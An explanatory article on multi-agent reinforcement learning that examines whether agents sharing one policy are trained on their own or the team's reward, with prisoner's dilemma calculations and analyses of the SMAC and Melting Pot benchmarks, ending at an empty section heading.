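# Whose reward agents are trained on: defaults in multi-agent reinforcement learning libraries and benchmarks

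## What has to be decided when one policy plays several agents

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error in an environment, usually a simulation or a game. After each step the environment returns a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase its total reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers, called agents, act in one environment at the same time, such as robots in a warehouse or players on a football pitch. Often a single neural network controls all of them. The environment may still produce a separate reward for each agent, so someone has to decide whether the network learns from each agent's own reward, the team's total, or a blend. These choices can train opposite behaviour in the same game, and in practice a software default often determines which one is used.

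### Agents, policies, rewards and returns

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses level-based foraging as its running example. In this game, agents, the decision-makers, move around a grid and collect items. At each time step, every agent receives an observation, which is whatever it can see of the grid, and takes one of six actions: move in one of four directions, try to collect an item, or do nothing. Agents and items have levels, and a group of agents can collect an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level, so some items take two agents.

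A policy is the function that turns an agent's observation into probabilities for its actions. Here it is a neural network, and what it computes depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. (When agents see only part of the grid, the network usually takes in past observations too. "Observation" below covers both cases.)

The reward is the number that the environment gives an agent after a step. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one play of the game from start to finish. The sum is usually discounted, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, with γ a little below 1. In one foraging example, the textbook sets γ to 0.99 and ends episodes after at most 50 steps, so a reward 50 steps away would count for about 60 per cent of an immediate one. The goal of training is to raise the expected return.

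Policy-gradient methods, a large family of algorithms, do this quite directly. The agents play, and the algorithm then shifts the weights so that actions that turned out well become more probable and actions that turned out badly become less so. The algorithm measures this by each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. If a position usually leads to a return of 0.6 and this time the agent went on to collect 0.9, the advantage of its action is +0.3. Subtracting the expected value makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction, as long as the value subtracted does not depend on the action.

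Rewards are used only during training, so *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) distinguishes the agent from the algorithm. The algorithm uses rewards to compare policies, while the agents choose actions without them and could operate in an environment that had none. A trained network's inputs and outputs therefore don't show whose rewards it was trained on, and one has to look at the training code to find out.

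### One reward for all, or one reward each

Researchers describe multi-agent problems with two formal models, and the models differ in exactly the respect that matters here.

The more general model is the partially observable stochastic game, or POSG. It has a set of agents and a set of world states. Each agent i has its own set of actions, set of observations and reward function Rᵢ. One rule determines how the state changes after all agents have acted, and another determines what each agent then observes. The model doesn't constrain how the reward functions relate. They may be identical, sum to zero as in rock-paper-scissors, or partly conflict.

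The other is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is a POSG in which all the reward functions Rᵢ are equal, so every agent receives the value of a single function R.

Foraging can be set up with either a common reward or individual rewards. In the common-reward version that Albrecht and colleagues describe, every agent receives +1 whenever anyone collects an item. In the individual version, the agents that took part in the collection receive +1 and the others receive 0. The grid, moves and items are the same in both versions, but the difference in reward function changes the formal class of the problem.

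All agents in a Dec-POMDP share one reward, so the question of whose reward to use does not arise. Amato points out that the original MAPPO paper writes a separate advantage for each agent, but that this makes no difference in a Dec-POMDP because the advantages are all the same. A paper can therefore leave the question open without harm until somebody runs its algorithm on a game with individual rewards. The list (r₁, …, rₙ) must then either stay a list or be combined into one number. According to the textbook, adding the rewards up is one option for maximising total welfare, but there may be no way of combining them that leads to an equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.

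### Why one network plays several agents

Parameter sharing means using one set of weights as the policy of several agents. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1993 paper by Tan and, for deep networks, to two papers from 2017. Its appeal is mostly efficiency. The number of weights stays constant however many agents there are, and every agent's experience trains the same network. According to *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025), this effectively multiplies the training batch by the number of matching agents. *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) claims that N agents learn nearly N times faster and that their networks need nearly N times less memory.

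In the textbook's test, two agents on a six-by-six grid had to collect one item together. Versions that shared weights learned to do this in fewer steps, but those without sharing ended up with a similar policy. Faster learning is usually reason enough to share weights. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), the MAPPO paper, shares them in every benchmark whose agents have identical observation and action spaces, which is nearly all of its benchmarks.

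The drawback of sharing one policy is that agents with the same weights and the same observation behave the same way. If two agents must reach different landmarks, and each sees only where the landmarks lie relative to itself, a single policy has no way to tell the agents apart and send one left and the other right. The usual fix is to add each agent's index to its observation. Terry and colleagues proved that, for any POSG, one policy that receives the index can in principle reproduce every agent's best individual policy. In practice, a network may lack the capacity to hold several quite different strategies, so *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) instead sorts similar agents into groups before training and gives each group its own network.

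Agents can share a policy without sharing a reward. The proof by Terry and colleagues covers games in which every agent has its own reward function. The 2017 paper on deterministic policy gradients defines reward sharing and network sharing separately, and extends its shared network to interchangeable agents that need not share a reward. In the textbook's sample code, a programmer turns on parameter sharing by replacing a class that builds n networks with a class that builds one network and calls it n times, and neither class contains a reward.

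### The update, in its individual and team forms

Write π(aᵢ | oᵢ) for the probability that the shared policy gives to agent i's action aᵢ after observation oᵢ. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ), is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. A policy-gradient step with shared weights moves them along

Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

where the sum runs over all agents and Aᵢ is an advantage. A positive Aᵢ makes agent i's action more probable next time, and a negative one makes it less probable.

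The formula has a sum over agents in it, and this is where misreadings start. In code the sum appears as a loss: the program computes one term per agent, adds the terms, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. It is tempting to conclude that the network therefore learns to maximise the agents' total reward. Whether it does depends on what went into each Aᵢ. In the textbook's independent actor-critic algorithm, which sums its loss over agents in just this way, the advantage for agent i is

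Aᵢ = rᵢ + γV(next oᵢ) − V(oᵢ)

where V is the network's estimate of the return still to come. Only agent i's own reward enters. Each action becomes more or less probable according to what it brought the agent that took it, and adding the terms together changes nothing about that.

The team form uses the same sum with a different advantage. Every agent's action gets the advantage computed from the total reward, which (if the expected values add up too) is A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ. Multiplying out shows what the team form adds:

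Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Aⱼ · ∇ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

The first part is the individual update. The second consists of cross-terms, in which agent j's reward raises or lowers the probability of agent i's action. With ten agents, there are ten individual terms and ninety cross-terms.

The cross-terms make the step follow the gradient of the joint return, the expected sum of all the agents' rewards. The agents choose their actions separately, so the probability of their joint action is the product of their individual probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per agent. The general policy-gradient rule multiplies the quantity to be maximised by the gradient of that logarithm. If that quantity is the total reward, it multiplies every agent's term, including the other agents' rewards as well as the agent's own. Amato credits Peshkin and colleagues with showing in 2000 that the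 gradient splits this way for agents with a joint reward, so agents that each follow their own part together follow the joint gradient.

Whose reward enters the advantage is part of the objective in all but two situations. If the environment gives every agent the same reward, all the Aᵢ carry the same information and the two forms point in the same direction. If no agent can affect another's reward, the cross-terms average to zero and add only noise. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020), in *PettingZoo*, describe an environment of the second kind, which they built for debugging: each agent paces its own prison cell and earns 1 each time it crosses from one end to the other.

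Team reward is not always better than individual reward. If one network plays both sides of Pong, a zero-sum game, the two rewards always add up to zero, so a network trained on their sum has nothing to learn from. Individual reward is the only useful choice in such games, and training on it amounts to ordinary self-play.

### A prisoner's dilemma with one shared policy

The smallest game in which the two forms differ has two agents, one step and two actions, cooperate and defect. If both agents cooperate, each receives a reward of 3. If both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. Both agents use the same policy, which is a single number p, the probability of cooperating, and they draw their actions independently.

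Take individual reward first. Against a partner that cooperates with probability p, an agent that cooperates earns 3p on average. An agent that defects earns 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Cooperating changes its reward by

3p − (1 + 4p) = −1 − p

and this difference is each agent's gradient with respect to p. It is negative for every p between 0 and 1. At p = 0.5 it is −1.5. Training lowers p until the policy always defects.

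Now put the sum of both rewards into the advantage. When an agent cooperates, the sum is 6 if the partner cooperates and 5 if it defects, on average 5 + p. When the agent defects, the sum is 5 or 2, on average 2 + 3p. The difference is

(5 + p) − (2 + 3p) = 3 − 2p

which is positive for every p from 0 to 1 and equals +2 at p = 0.5. Training raises p until the policy always cooperates.

The same numbers come out of the update rule itself. At p = 0.5 the four outcomes are equally likely, an agent expects 2.25 for itself, and the expected sum is 4.5. For agent 1's action the advantages are:

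| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's reward | Sum of rewards | Advantage from own reward | Advantage from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 6 | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 | −2.25 | +0.5 |
| defects | cooperates | 5 | 5 | +2.75 | +0.5 |
| defects | defects | 1 | 2 | −1.25 | −2.5 |

At p = 0.5, the gradient of the log-probability is +2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. Multiplying each advantage by the matching gradient and averaging over the four rows gives −1.5 for the own-reward column and +2 for the sum. Most of the difference comes from the two middle rows. Under individual reward, defecting against a cooperator earns the most and cooperating with a defector earns the least, while the summed reward is the same for both outcomes.

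Only the second calculation follows the gradient of the joint return. When both agents play p, the expected total is 2 + 6p − 2p². Its slope is 6 − 4p, with each agent contributing 3 − 2p. The individual updates add up to −2 − 2p, which has the opposite sign for every p from 0 to 1. Using the average of the two rewards instead of the sum would halve the team gradient without changing its direction.

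Two copies of one network fail to cooperate under individual reward because the individual update treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. Both copies always cooperate with the same probability p, and each copy's expected reward, 1 + 3p − p², rises with p. But with the partner held fixed, the derivative is −1 − p, so individual training lowers p and each agent's return falls from 2.25 to 1. Changing the shared p also changes what the partner does, and the partner's cooperation increases the agent's expected reward at a rate of 4 − p. Adding this cross-term to −1 − p gives 3 − 2p, the full derivative of the expected reward. Team training raises each agent's return from 2.25 to 3.

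A learner can also compute the two gradients separately. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) estimates individual and collective returns with separate value networks, derives a policy gradient from each, and combines the two into a single update. In the dilemma above, these gradients would have opposite signs.

### What "selfish" and "cooperative" mean here

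From here on, training is selfish if the advantage of each action comes from the reward of the agent that took it, and cooperative if the advantage comes from the reward of the whole team. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) makes the same distinction. It gives an agent the utility (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's, and calls the agent perfectly selfish at α = 0 and fully prosocial at α = 0.5, where both rewards have equal weight. Values in between give a mixed reward. Both terms describe the training objective, which the trained policy's behavior may not match, since selfish training can produce cooperative behavior and cooperative training can produce selfish behavior.

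In the Stag Hunt, the game in that paper's title, selfish training can produce cooperation. Two players each choose to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or to forage alone. In the paper's experiments, a joint hunt gives each player a reward of 2 and foraging gives 1 whatever the other does, while the reward for hunting alone varies. If that last reward is 0, a selfishly trained agent gains by hunting whenever its partner hunts more than half the time. A shared policy that starts out hunting 60 per cent of the time will learn to hunt every time, which would look like perfect teamwork to an observer. If the policy starts at 40 per cent, the same training ends with both players foraging.

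The reverse case arises in the same prisoner's dilemma if the reward for exploiting a cooperator rises from 5 to 7. One defector and one cooperator now earn 7 between them, more than the 6 from mutual cooperation. The team gradient becomes 5 − 6p, and training settles at a cooperation probability of p = 5/6, so a policy trained only to maximize the team's total reward defects one time in six. If the policy also received the agent's index, it could earn more for the team by having one agent always defect and the other always cooperate, though a list of who defected on whom would make it look ruthless.

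### Five places where the choice can sit

Suppose agent 1 in the foraging game collects an item by itself while agent 2 is elsewhere. The choice of reward can be made at five points between that event and a published result.

The first choice is in the environment's reward function, which may return (1, 0), rewarding only the agent that collected the item, or (1, 1), rewarding both agents. If it returns (1, 1), later code that receives only the rewards cannot recover the individual rewards, because it cannot tell which agent collected the item.

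The next layer is the wrapper, code around the environment that changes what reaches the learner. Programmers need wrappers because multi-agent environments have no single standard interface. The textbook's code, for example, takes a list of n rewards from each step and relies on wrappers for environments that work differently. A wrapper that turns the rewards (1, 0) into (1, 1), or into the single number 1, changes the objective from selfish to cooperative, even though the underlying game is the same.

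The policy mapping assigns each agent to the policy that controls it. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* writes it as a function from agents to policies. The mapping determines which weights each reward updates, without changing the rewards themselves. If both agents map to one policy, agent 1's reward of 1 and agent 2's reward of 0 both train the same network, each paired with the action of the agent that received it. If a programmer instead treats the pair as one agent that picks a joint action, the learner needs a single reward, so someone has to combine the two.

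The learner, the library code that computes advantages and updates the weights, may keep the agents' rewards separate or add them up before doing so. Some algorithms don't allow a choice. Value decomposition, for example, combines per-agent values into one team value, which has to be fitted to a team reward.

The last decision is which score to report. The score does not directly affect the weights, but researchers use it to compare methods and tune settings. In the foraging example, the total is 1 whether the network trained on (1, 0) or on (1, 1) divided by the number of agents, so readers cannot tell which objective was used if a paper reports only the team's total.

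## Benchmarks that give the whole team one reward

In many cooperative benchmarks, the environment determines whose reward the agents learn from before any library code runs. The best-known example is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) released it in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* because most papers on cooperative learning used their own toy problems, which made progress hard to measure. Each agent controls one soldier and sees only what is near it, while the game's built-in AI controls the enemy army. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

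SMAC is a Dec-POMDP, so it has one reward function for the whole team. The example program in the repository of WhiRL's *SMAC* (WhiRL is the Oxford group that maintains it) loads a battle with eight marines, collects one action per marine in a list, and runs this line:

`reward, terminated, _ = env.step(actions)`

Eight actions go in and a single number comes out as the reward.

### What the number contains

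By default the reward has three components, which *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes as a sum:

damage to enemies + 10 for each enemy killed + 200 for winning the battle

Damage includes hit points and shield points, which some units have in addition to health. The environment divides the sum of damage and bonuses by the most a team could collect (all enemy health and shields plus all bonuses), then multiplies by 20 (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023, *SMAClite*). A won battle therefore returns about 20. It can return more because some units regenerate, which lets the team remove the same points twice.

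The easiest battle, called 3m, has three marines on each side. A marine has 45 hit points and takes 6 off an opponent with each attack, according to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022). The most a team can collect before rescaling is 3 × 45 + 3 × 10 + 200 = 365. Suppose that in one step marine 1 kills an enemy that had 6 hit points left, marine 2 hits a different enemy, and marine 3 stands still. The reward is

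(6 + 6 + 10) × 20 / 365 ≈ 1.21

and it goes to all three marines. Marine 1 brought in 16 of the 22 points, marine 2 brought in 6 and marine 3 none.

The bonus for winning stays at 200 however many enemies there are, so it matters less in larger battles. The same arithmetic for 27m_vs_30m, in which 27 marines face 30, gives:

| Component | Maximum in 3m | Share | Maximum in 27m_vs_30m | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
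| Damage | 135 | 37% | 1,350 | 73% |
| Kills | 30 | 8% | 300 | 16% |
| Victory | 200 | 55% | 200 | 11% |

A team that kills 29 of the 30 enemies and then loses still receives a return of 17.2 out of 20. In 3m, a team that kills two of the three enemies and loses receives 6.0. The benchmark's main metric is the percentage of battles won, so in large battles a team can get close to the maximum return without winning any.

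Flags let users change what the team earns points for, but every unit still receives the same reward. Samvelyan and colleagues discourage tuning the reward separately for each battle. One option drops the shaping and gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Another subtracts points when the team's own units are damaged or killed, and *UneVEn* (2020) gives the default weight of these penalties as 0.5. The SMAC paper lists such penalties as part of the default reward, but the default that Michalski and colleagues reproduce has only the three positive terms. If the enemy had taken 12 hit points off marine 3 in the step above, the second option would lower the sum from 22 to 16, and marines 1 and 2 would lose as much reward as marine 3.

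### SMACv2, SMAX and the wrappers

SMAC has two successors, and both keep the team reward. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) showed that the original battles vary too little. In some of them, a policy that saw only the time step and the agent's index won as often as one that saw the battlefield. SMACv2 therefore randomises the units and their starting positions. Its only change to the reward fixes a bug that could reward the team when enemies healed, and the step function still returns one reward for the whole team.

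SMAX is a reimplementation in JAX, a Python library for fast computation on graphics processors. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues built it in *JaxMARL* (2023) to avoid running the StarCraft II engine. It changes the reward weights so that half of the total return comes from damage and half from winning, as *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026) describes. Victory therefore counts for as much in a large battle as in a small one. The JaxMARL interface passes rewards as a dictionary with one entry per agent, but SMAX puts the same team value in every ally's entry.

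SMAX is still used as a cooperative test bed, for example in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026). *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) compares SMAX's default reward with a version that replaces the damage reward with a bonus for each kill, and with one that gives a reward only at the end. These versions differ in how often the reward arrives, but all of them reward the team as a whole.

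Wrappers for the original SMAC handle the single number in different ways. The training library xuance expects one reward per agent, so its wrapper copies the number:

`reward_dict = {k: reward for k in self.agents}`

TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, keeps the single team reward in its SMACv2 environment. *Source code for torchrl.envs.libs.smacv2* shows a five-step sample from a battle with ten agents. The sample has observations and actions for each agent but only one reward per step, stored outside the group of agents.

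The copied dictionary makes SMAC a poor test of how a library treats individual rewards. A learner might use each agent's own entry, average the entries, or mistakenly read only the first one, and on SMAC all three give 1.21. Adding the entries gives 3.62, which changes the size of the reward but not which behaviour earns the most. In the foraging game with individual rewards, using each agent's own entry is selfish training, averaging is cooperative training, and reading only the first entry trains every agent to increase agent 1's reward. A library can therefore reproduce the published SMAC results and still, on a game with individual rewards, train agents on a reward the user didn't expect.

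Other cooperative benchmarks also reward the team. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and share a single score. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare soups in a kitchen, and each delivery rewards both equally. But the original Overcooked software also records small shaping rewards separately for each cook, for instance for putting an ingredient in a pot. If training code adds each cook's own shaping reward to the shared one, the objective is partly individual for as long as the shaping lasts.

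### Why nobody can recover the individual rewards

As in the foraging game with a common reward, the reward alone doesn't show which agent earned it. The full game state would help, since it includes every unit's health and last action, but it would not settle every case. If two marines shoot the same enemy in the same step and it dies, the team gets one kill bonus, and it is not obvious which marine earned it. The 200 points for winning, more than half of the total in 3m, are also not tied to any particular agent. Anyone who wants individual rewards has to invent a rule for dividing these points and build it into the environment, as was done in one SMACv2 experiment described later.

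Some environments compute individual amounts and then discard them. mate-gym's *Reward Structure* describes a game of cameras and moving targets in which the software calculates what each target earned from deliveries and lost to the cameras, then adds these amounts into one team reward.

All training on SMAC's reward is therefore cooperative in the sense defined earlier, even when the method has "independent" in its name. Independent Q-learning and IPPO learn a separate value estimate from each agent's own observations, but on SMAC they estimate the team's return. A good SMAC score for IPPO is evidence that agents can learn to cooperate without seeing each other's observations, but it isn't evidence about whether they would cooperate if each were trained on its own reward.

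### The lazy-agent problem

Marine 3 did nothing and received a reward of 1.21. Suppose the network had predicted a team reward of 0.66 for that step, the amount given for 12 points of damage. If we ignore later rewards, the advantage is +0.55 for all three marines, so the update makes both standing still and the shot that killed an enemy more likely. The credit-assignment problem is working out which agents deserve credit for a shared reward. A lazy agent is one that learns to do little because its teammates earn the reward.

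Averaging over many steps corrects this mistake. If marine 3 had also fired, the team would have earned another 0.33, so on average, shooting earns more than standing still. But random variation in the teammates' damage makes this difference harder to detect. If each teammate independently lands a shot half the time, the combined damage from two teammates has a standard deviation of about 4 hit points, less than the 6 that marine 3 can add. With 26 teammates, it is about 15. The variance is 13 times as large, so the learner needs roughly 13 times as many samples to estimate the effect of one marine's action with the same precision.

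Some reasons for laziness remain even with more data. The reward for a battle has a ceiling, because the enemy has only so many hit points to lose. If marines 1 and 2 can win 3m by themselves, the team collects 20 whether or not marine 3 fights, and only discounting gives marine 3 a slight reason to help finish sooner. Marine 3 may even get in the way while it is learning. If so, it learns from the team reward to stay back, which is consistent with the team objective.

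The original SMAC results fit the idea that credit gets harder to assign in large teams. Samvelyan and colleagues trained three methods in battles with eight and with 25 marines a side. In the larger battle, the median win rate fell from 100 to 72 per cent for QMIX, from 91 to 16 for independent Q-learning, and from 95 to 10 for COMA, a policy-gradient method designed for credit assignment. The results don't establish that credit assignment caused the drop, because larger battles also give each agent more possible targets and demand more coordination, which is the explanation Samvelyan and colleagues offer.

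Much of the work on SMAC tries to estimate each agent's contribution. QMIX uses value decomposition, which gives each agent its own value. *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* computes a separate advantage for each agent, and *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents on additional individual rewards learned with the help of human expertise.

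An agent's contribution to the team is distinct from its individual reward. In the battle 2m_vs_1z, two marines beat a stronger enemy by taking turns to fire, so that each draws the enemy away from the other. A marine deals no damage while it draws the enemy away, so it would earn nothing at that moment from an individual reward for damage. Its contribution may still be large, because its partner would otherwise die. Good credit assignment makes an agent better at serving the team while keeping the objective cooperative.

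### The case for team-only benchmarks

One reason Samvelyan and colleagues give for studying cooperative problems is that many practical systems have a single operator who can state one overall goal, such as reducing traffic. The operator of a fleet of vehicles has no reason to care which vehicle gets the credit.

Their other reason is that results are easier to compare. In a general-sum game, where the agents' interests partly conflict, a policy's score depends on whom it plays against, so researchers have to agree on a set of opponents before they can compare methods. SMAC always uses the same scripted enemy and measures how often the team wins. Two laboratories can compare win rates directly if they run the same version of StarCraft II.

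A third argument for a team reward is that individual rewards for damage would be a bad fit for several of the game's units. Medivacs heal and cannot attack, so they would earn nothing. In the battle so_many_banelings, seven soldiers face 32 enemies that explode on contact. The best strategy is to spread out and absorb the explosions separately, which the SMAC paper describes as a sacrifice. A team reward covers all of this without anyone having to decide how much each kind of help is worth. By contrast, a large battle game in the MAgent2 collection rewards agents individually, and Farama warns in the documentation that this makes coordination difficult.

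The objection to these benchmarks is that a field that tests mostly on shared-reward games will learn little about other kinds. SMAC is one of the two most used environments in the field, according to Rutherford and colleagues, and in it no agent can gain at a teammate's expense. Researchers therefore cannot use it to study free-riding for private gain, bargaining or fairness, or to test whether a method stays cooperative when interests diverge.

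This is a weak criticism of SMAC's design, since the SMAC paper states plainly that it studies fully cooperative tasks. It is a stronger criticism of how people choose benchmarks. Ellis and colleagues advise testing on several benchmarks, which guards against the quirks of any one game but helps here only if the games differ in whom they reward. Rutherford and colleagues recommend minimal sets of environments for different kinds of research. For methods that pool the agents' information during training, they recommend SMAX, Hanabi and Overcooked, and they list games with conflicting interests separately. A researcher can therefore follow both pieces of advice, test on three different games, and never train an agent whose main reward differs from its teammates'.

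## Benchmarks that give each agent its own reward

Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games built mainly at DeepMind, gives every player its own reward. In most of its games, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the collection with 21 games, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50.

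In Clean Up, one of the original games, each of seven players gets a reward of 1 for every apple it eats. Apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean, and players have to leave the orchard to clean it. Cleaning earns no reward, so each player does best if the others clean while it eats. If all seven leave the cleaning to others, the apples stop growing.

In Commons Harvest, an eaten apple grows back with a probability of 0.025 per step if at least three apples remain nearby, 0.005 if two remain, 0.001 if one remains and 0 if none do. A player alone in the orchard would therefore leave the last apple of a patch so that the others could grow back, but a player in a group has little reason to leave it because somebody else may eat it.

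### Testing with strangers

Leibo and colleagues call the game, with its map and rules, the substrate. Researchers may train their agents, the focal population, in it for as long as they like. During a test, unfamiliar bots from a background population fill some of the player slots. A scenario is a substrate with a particular mix of focal and background players. Focal agents do not learn during a test, so they have to play with the unfamiliar bots using what they learned from training with each other.

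The designers trained most of the bots with special rewards to produce particular habits. In resident scenarios the focal players outnumber the bots, which tests whether they keep cooperating when a few outsiders are present. One in Clean Up puts four focal players with three bots that eat apples and never clean. In visitor scenarios the focal players are the minority and may have to adapt to the bots' conventions. One in Clean Up puts three focal players with four bots that clean and rarely eat. The 2021 version also has a universalisation test, in which copies of a single trained agent fill every slot.

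### What the score counts

The score in a scenario is the focal per-capita return, the average return of the focal players. With m focal players it is

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

where Rᵢ is the total reward of focal player i over an episode. The background players' returns do not enter. Agapiou and colleagues explain that they could not use the total over all players throughout the suite, because in a zero-sum game that total is always zero.

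Suppose three focal players and one background player harvest apples, and a researcher compares two sets of trained agents:

| Trained agents | Focal player 1 | Focal player 2 | Focal player 3 | Background player | Score | Total apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Set B | 20 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 38 |

Set B scores higher, even though one of its players earns nothing, the stranger loses most of its harvest, and the four players together collect fewer apples.

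Returns differ widely between games, so Leibo and colleagues rescale them. In each scenario the worst agent gets 0, the best gets 1, and the others fall in between in proportion to their returns. The worst agent usually acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", which trains directly in the test scenario on its own reward. If a random agent earned 2 in the example and an exploiter 22, set A would score 0.4 and set B 0.5.

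Exploiters train selfishly, so they set a poor upper limit for this scale when success requires cooperation. In the Clean Up scenario with three bots that never clean, exploiters earned 0.0, the same as random agents, while one group of agents trained on a shared reward earned 28.4. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards within the focal group might set a better limit.

In Coins, a game from the 2022 version, the lower end of the scale is misleading because random agents do so badly that every trained agent looks good by comparison. Agapiou and colleagues found that none of the trained agents had learned to cooperate. If a random agent earned −100 and the best agent 5, an agent that earned 0 would score 0.95.

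### Selfish and prosocial baselines

Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms: A3C, a standard actor-critic method; V-MPO, a newer method with strong results in single-agent games; and OPRE, a method designed for several agents. They trained each algorithm on individual reward and, except in zero-sum games, also trained a "prosocial" version on the per-capita return, which averages the rewards of all players. In Clean Up, which has seven players, an apple is worth 1 to the player that eats it under individual reward, and 1/7 to every player in the prosocial version.

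Each agent had its own weights. For a game with N players, Leibo and colleagues trained N agents and shuffled them among the player slots from episode to episode. Agapiou and colleagues did the same in most games, but in some two-player games they trained four or five agents and drew two for each episode. At test time they let one agent fill several slots. The prosocial results therefore show how a team reward affects separate networks trained together, and a single shared network might behave differently.

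Leibo and colleagues concluded that training on collective reward often gave policies that were less robust to unfamiliar partners. Their published returns cover both the individual-reward and group-reward versions of all three algorithms in 17 games, which gives 51 comparisons among agents that trained together. Individual reward led to the higher average return in 22 of these, group reward in 23, and six were ties. The same games have 62 scenarios with strangers, which gives 186 comparisons. Individual reward led to the higher average return in 139 of these, group reward in 44, and three were ties. Some of the gaps are tiny, and scenarios from the same game are not independent, but individual reward clearly had an advantage with strangers that it lacked among agents that trained together.

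V-MPO had the best average score of the three algorithms. In three of the games its focal players earned, on average:

| Game | Players | Trained on own reward | Trained on group reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 8 that trained together | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | mean of six scenarios with strangers | 17.3 | 8.1 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 16 that trained together | 16.3 | 65.7 |
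| Commons Harvest: Open | 14 focal, 2 strangers | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 10 focal, 6 strangers | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Clean Up | 7 that trained together | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Clean Up | 4 focal, 3 strangers that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Clean Up | 7 copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |

In Commons Harvest, the selfishly trained agents strip the orchard regardless of who else is playing. They earn about 16 each, compared with 30 for players that move at random when they play among themselves. Agents trained on group reward hold back and earn four times as much as the selfishly trained agents. Playing with two strangers who over-harvest and attack others with a beam removes most of this advantage, and playing with six removes all of it. According to Leibo and colleagues, this kind of loss occurs because prosocial agents meet only cooperators in training and so learn no defence against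 anyone else.

That explanation doesn't cover every case. In Stag Hunt, a visitor trained by V-MPO on group reward earned less than its selfish counterpart even among seven bots that nearly always hunt stag (18.1 against 29.8). These bots are good partners, so exploitation can hardly be the cause. The cause may be the game's rule for ties. When two stag hunters meet, they earn the same reward, but the one that fired its beam stays in the game while the other drops out for 200 steps. An agent trained on its own reward therefore gains by firing first, while under group reward it makes little difference which of the two drops out.

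In other games, the prosocial agents learned less. Commons Harvest: Closed divides the apples among rooms that a single player can defend. During training there, before any tests with unfamiliar players, V-MPO earned 99.4 on individual reward and 26.1 on group reward. Leibo and colleagues point to credit assignment and lazy agents, the same problems that a team reward causes in SMAC.

The result was the opposite in Clean Up, where all three algorithms ended training with a return of zero under individual reward because nobody cleaned. Group reward fixed this, apparently because the agents divided the labour, since V-MPO's return fell from 188.6 to 13.5 when one agent was copied into all seven slots. A policy that all players share from the start of training would have to learn both when to clean and when to eat, because it could not leave the cleaning to another network.

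Focal agents can also score well with strangers by taking advantage of them. In one scenario, a single focal agent joins seven bots in Chicken, a game in which two "doves" earn 3 each, but when a "hawk" meets a dove, the hawk earns 5 and the dove earns 2. All seven bots play dove. Leibo and colleagues describe hawk as the correct policy for the visitor, and V-MPO earned 76.7 there when trained on its own reward and 33.7 when trained on the group's. They also measured the background players' rewards, which were higher on average with prosocial agents, but this benefit is not included in the main score.

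Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison on the larger suite and again found that prosocial agents did worse overall. But they did best in Clean Up and two versions of Commons Harvest. They also did best in Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, where agents trained on individual reward had mostly earned higher returns with strangers in 2021. The two studies differ in their scenarios, their training settings and the way two of the algorithms rescale rewards, so it is hard to say why the result reversed. The reversal suggests that the 2021 finding depends a good deal on the particular agents and strangers used.

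In their 2022 study, Agapiou and colleagues trained the weights of the selfish baselines only on individual reward, but they tuned the algorithms' settings partly for collective return.

### What the example scripts train

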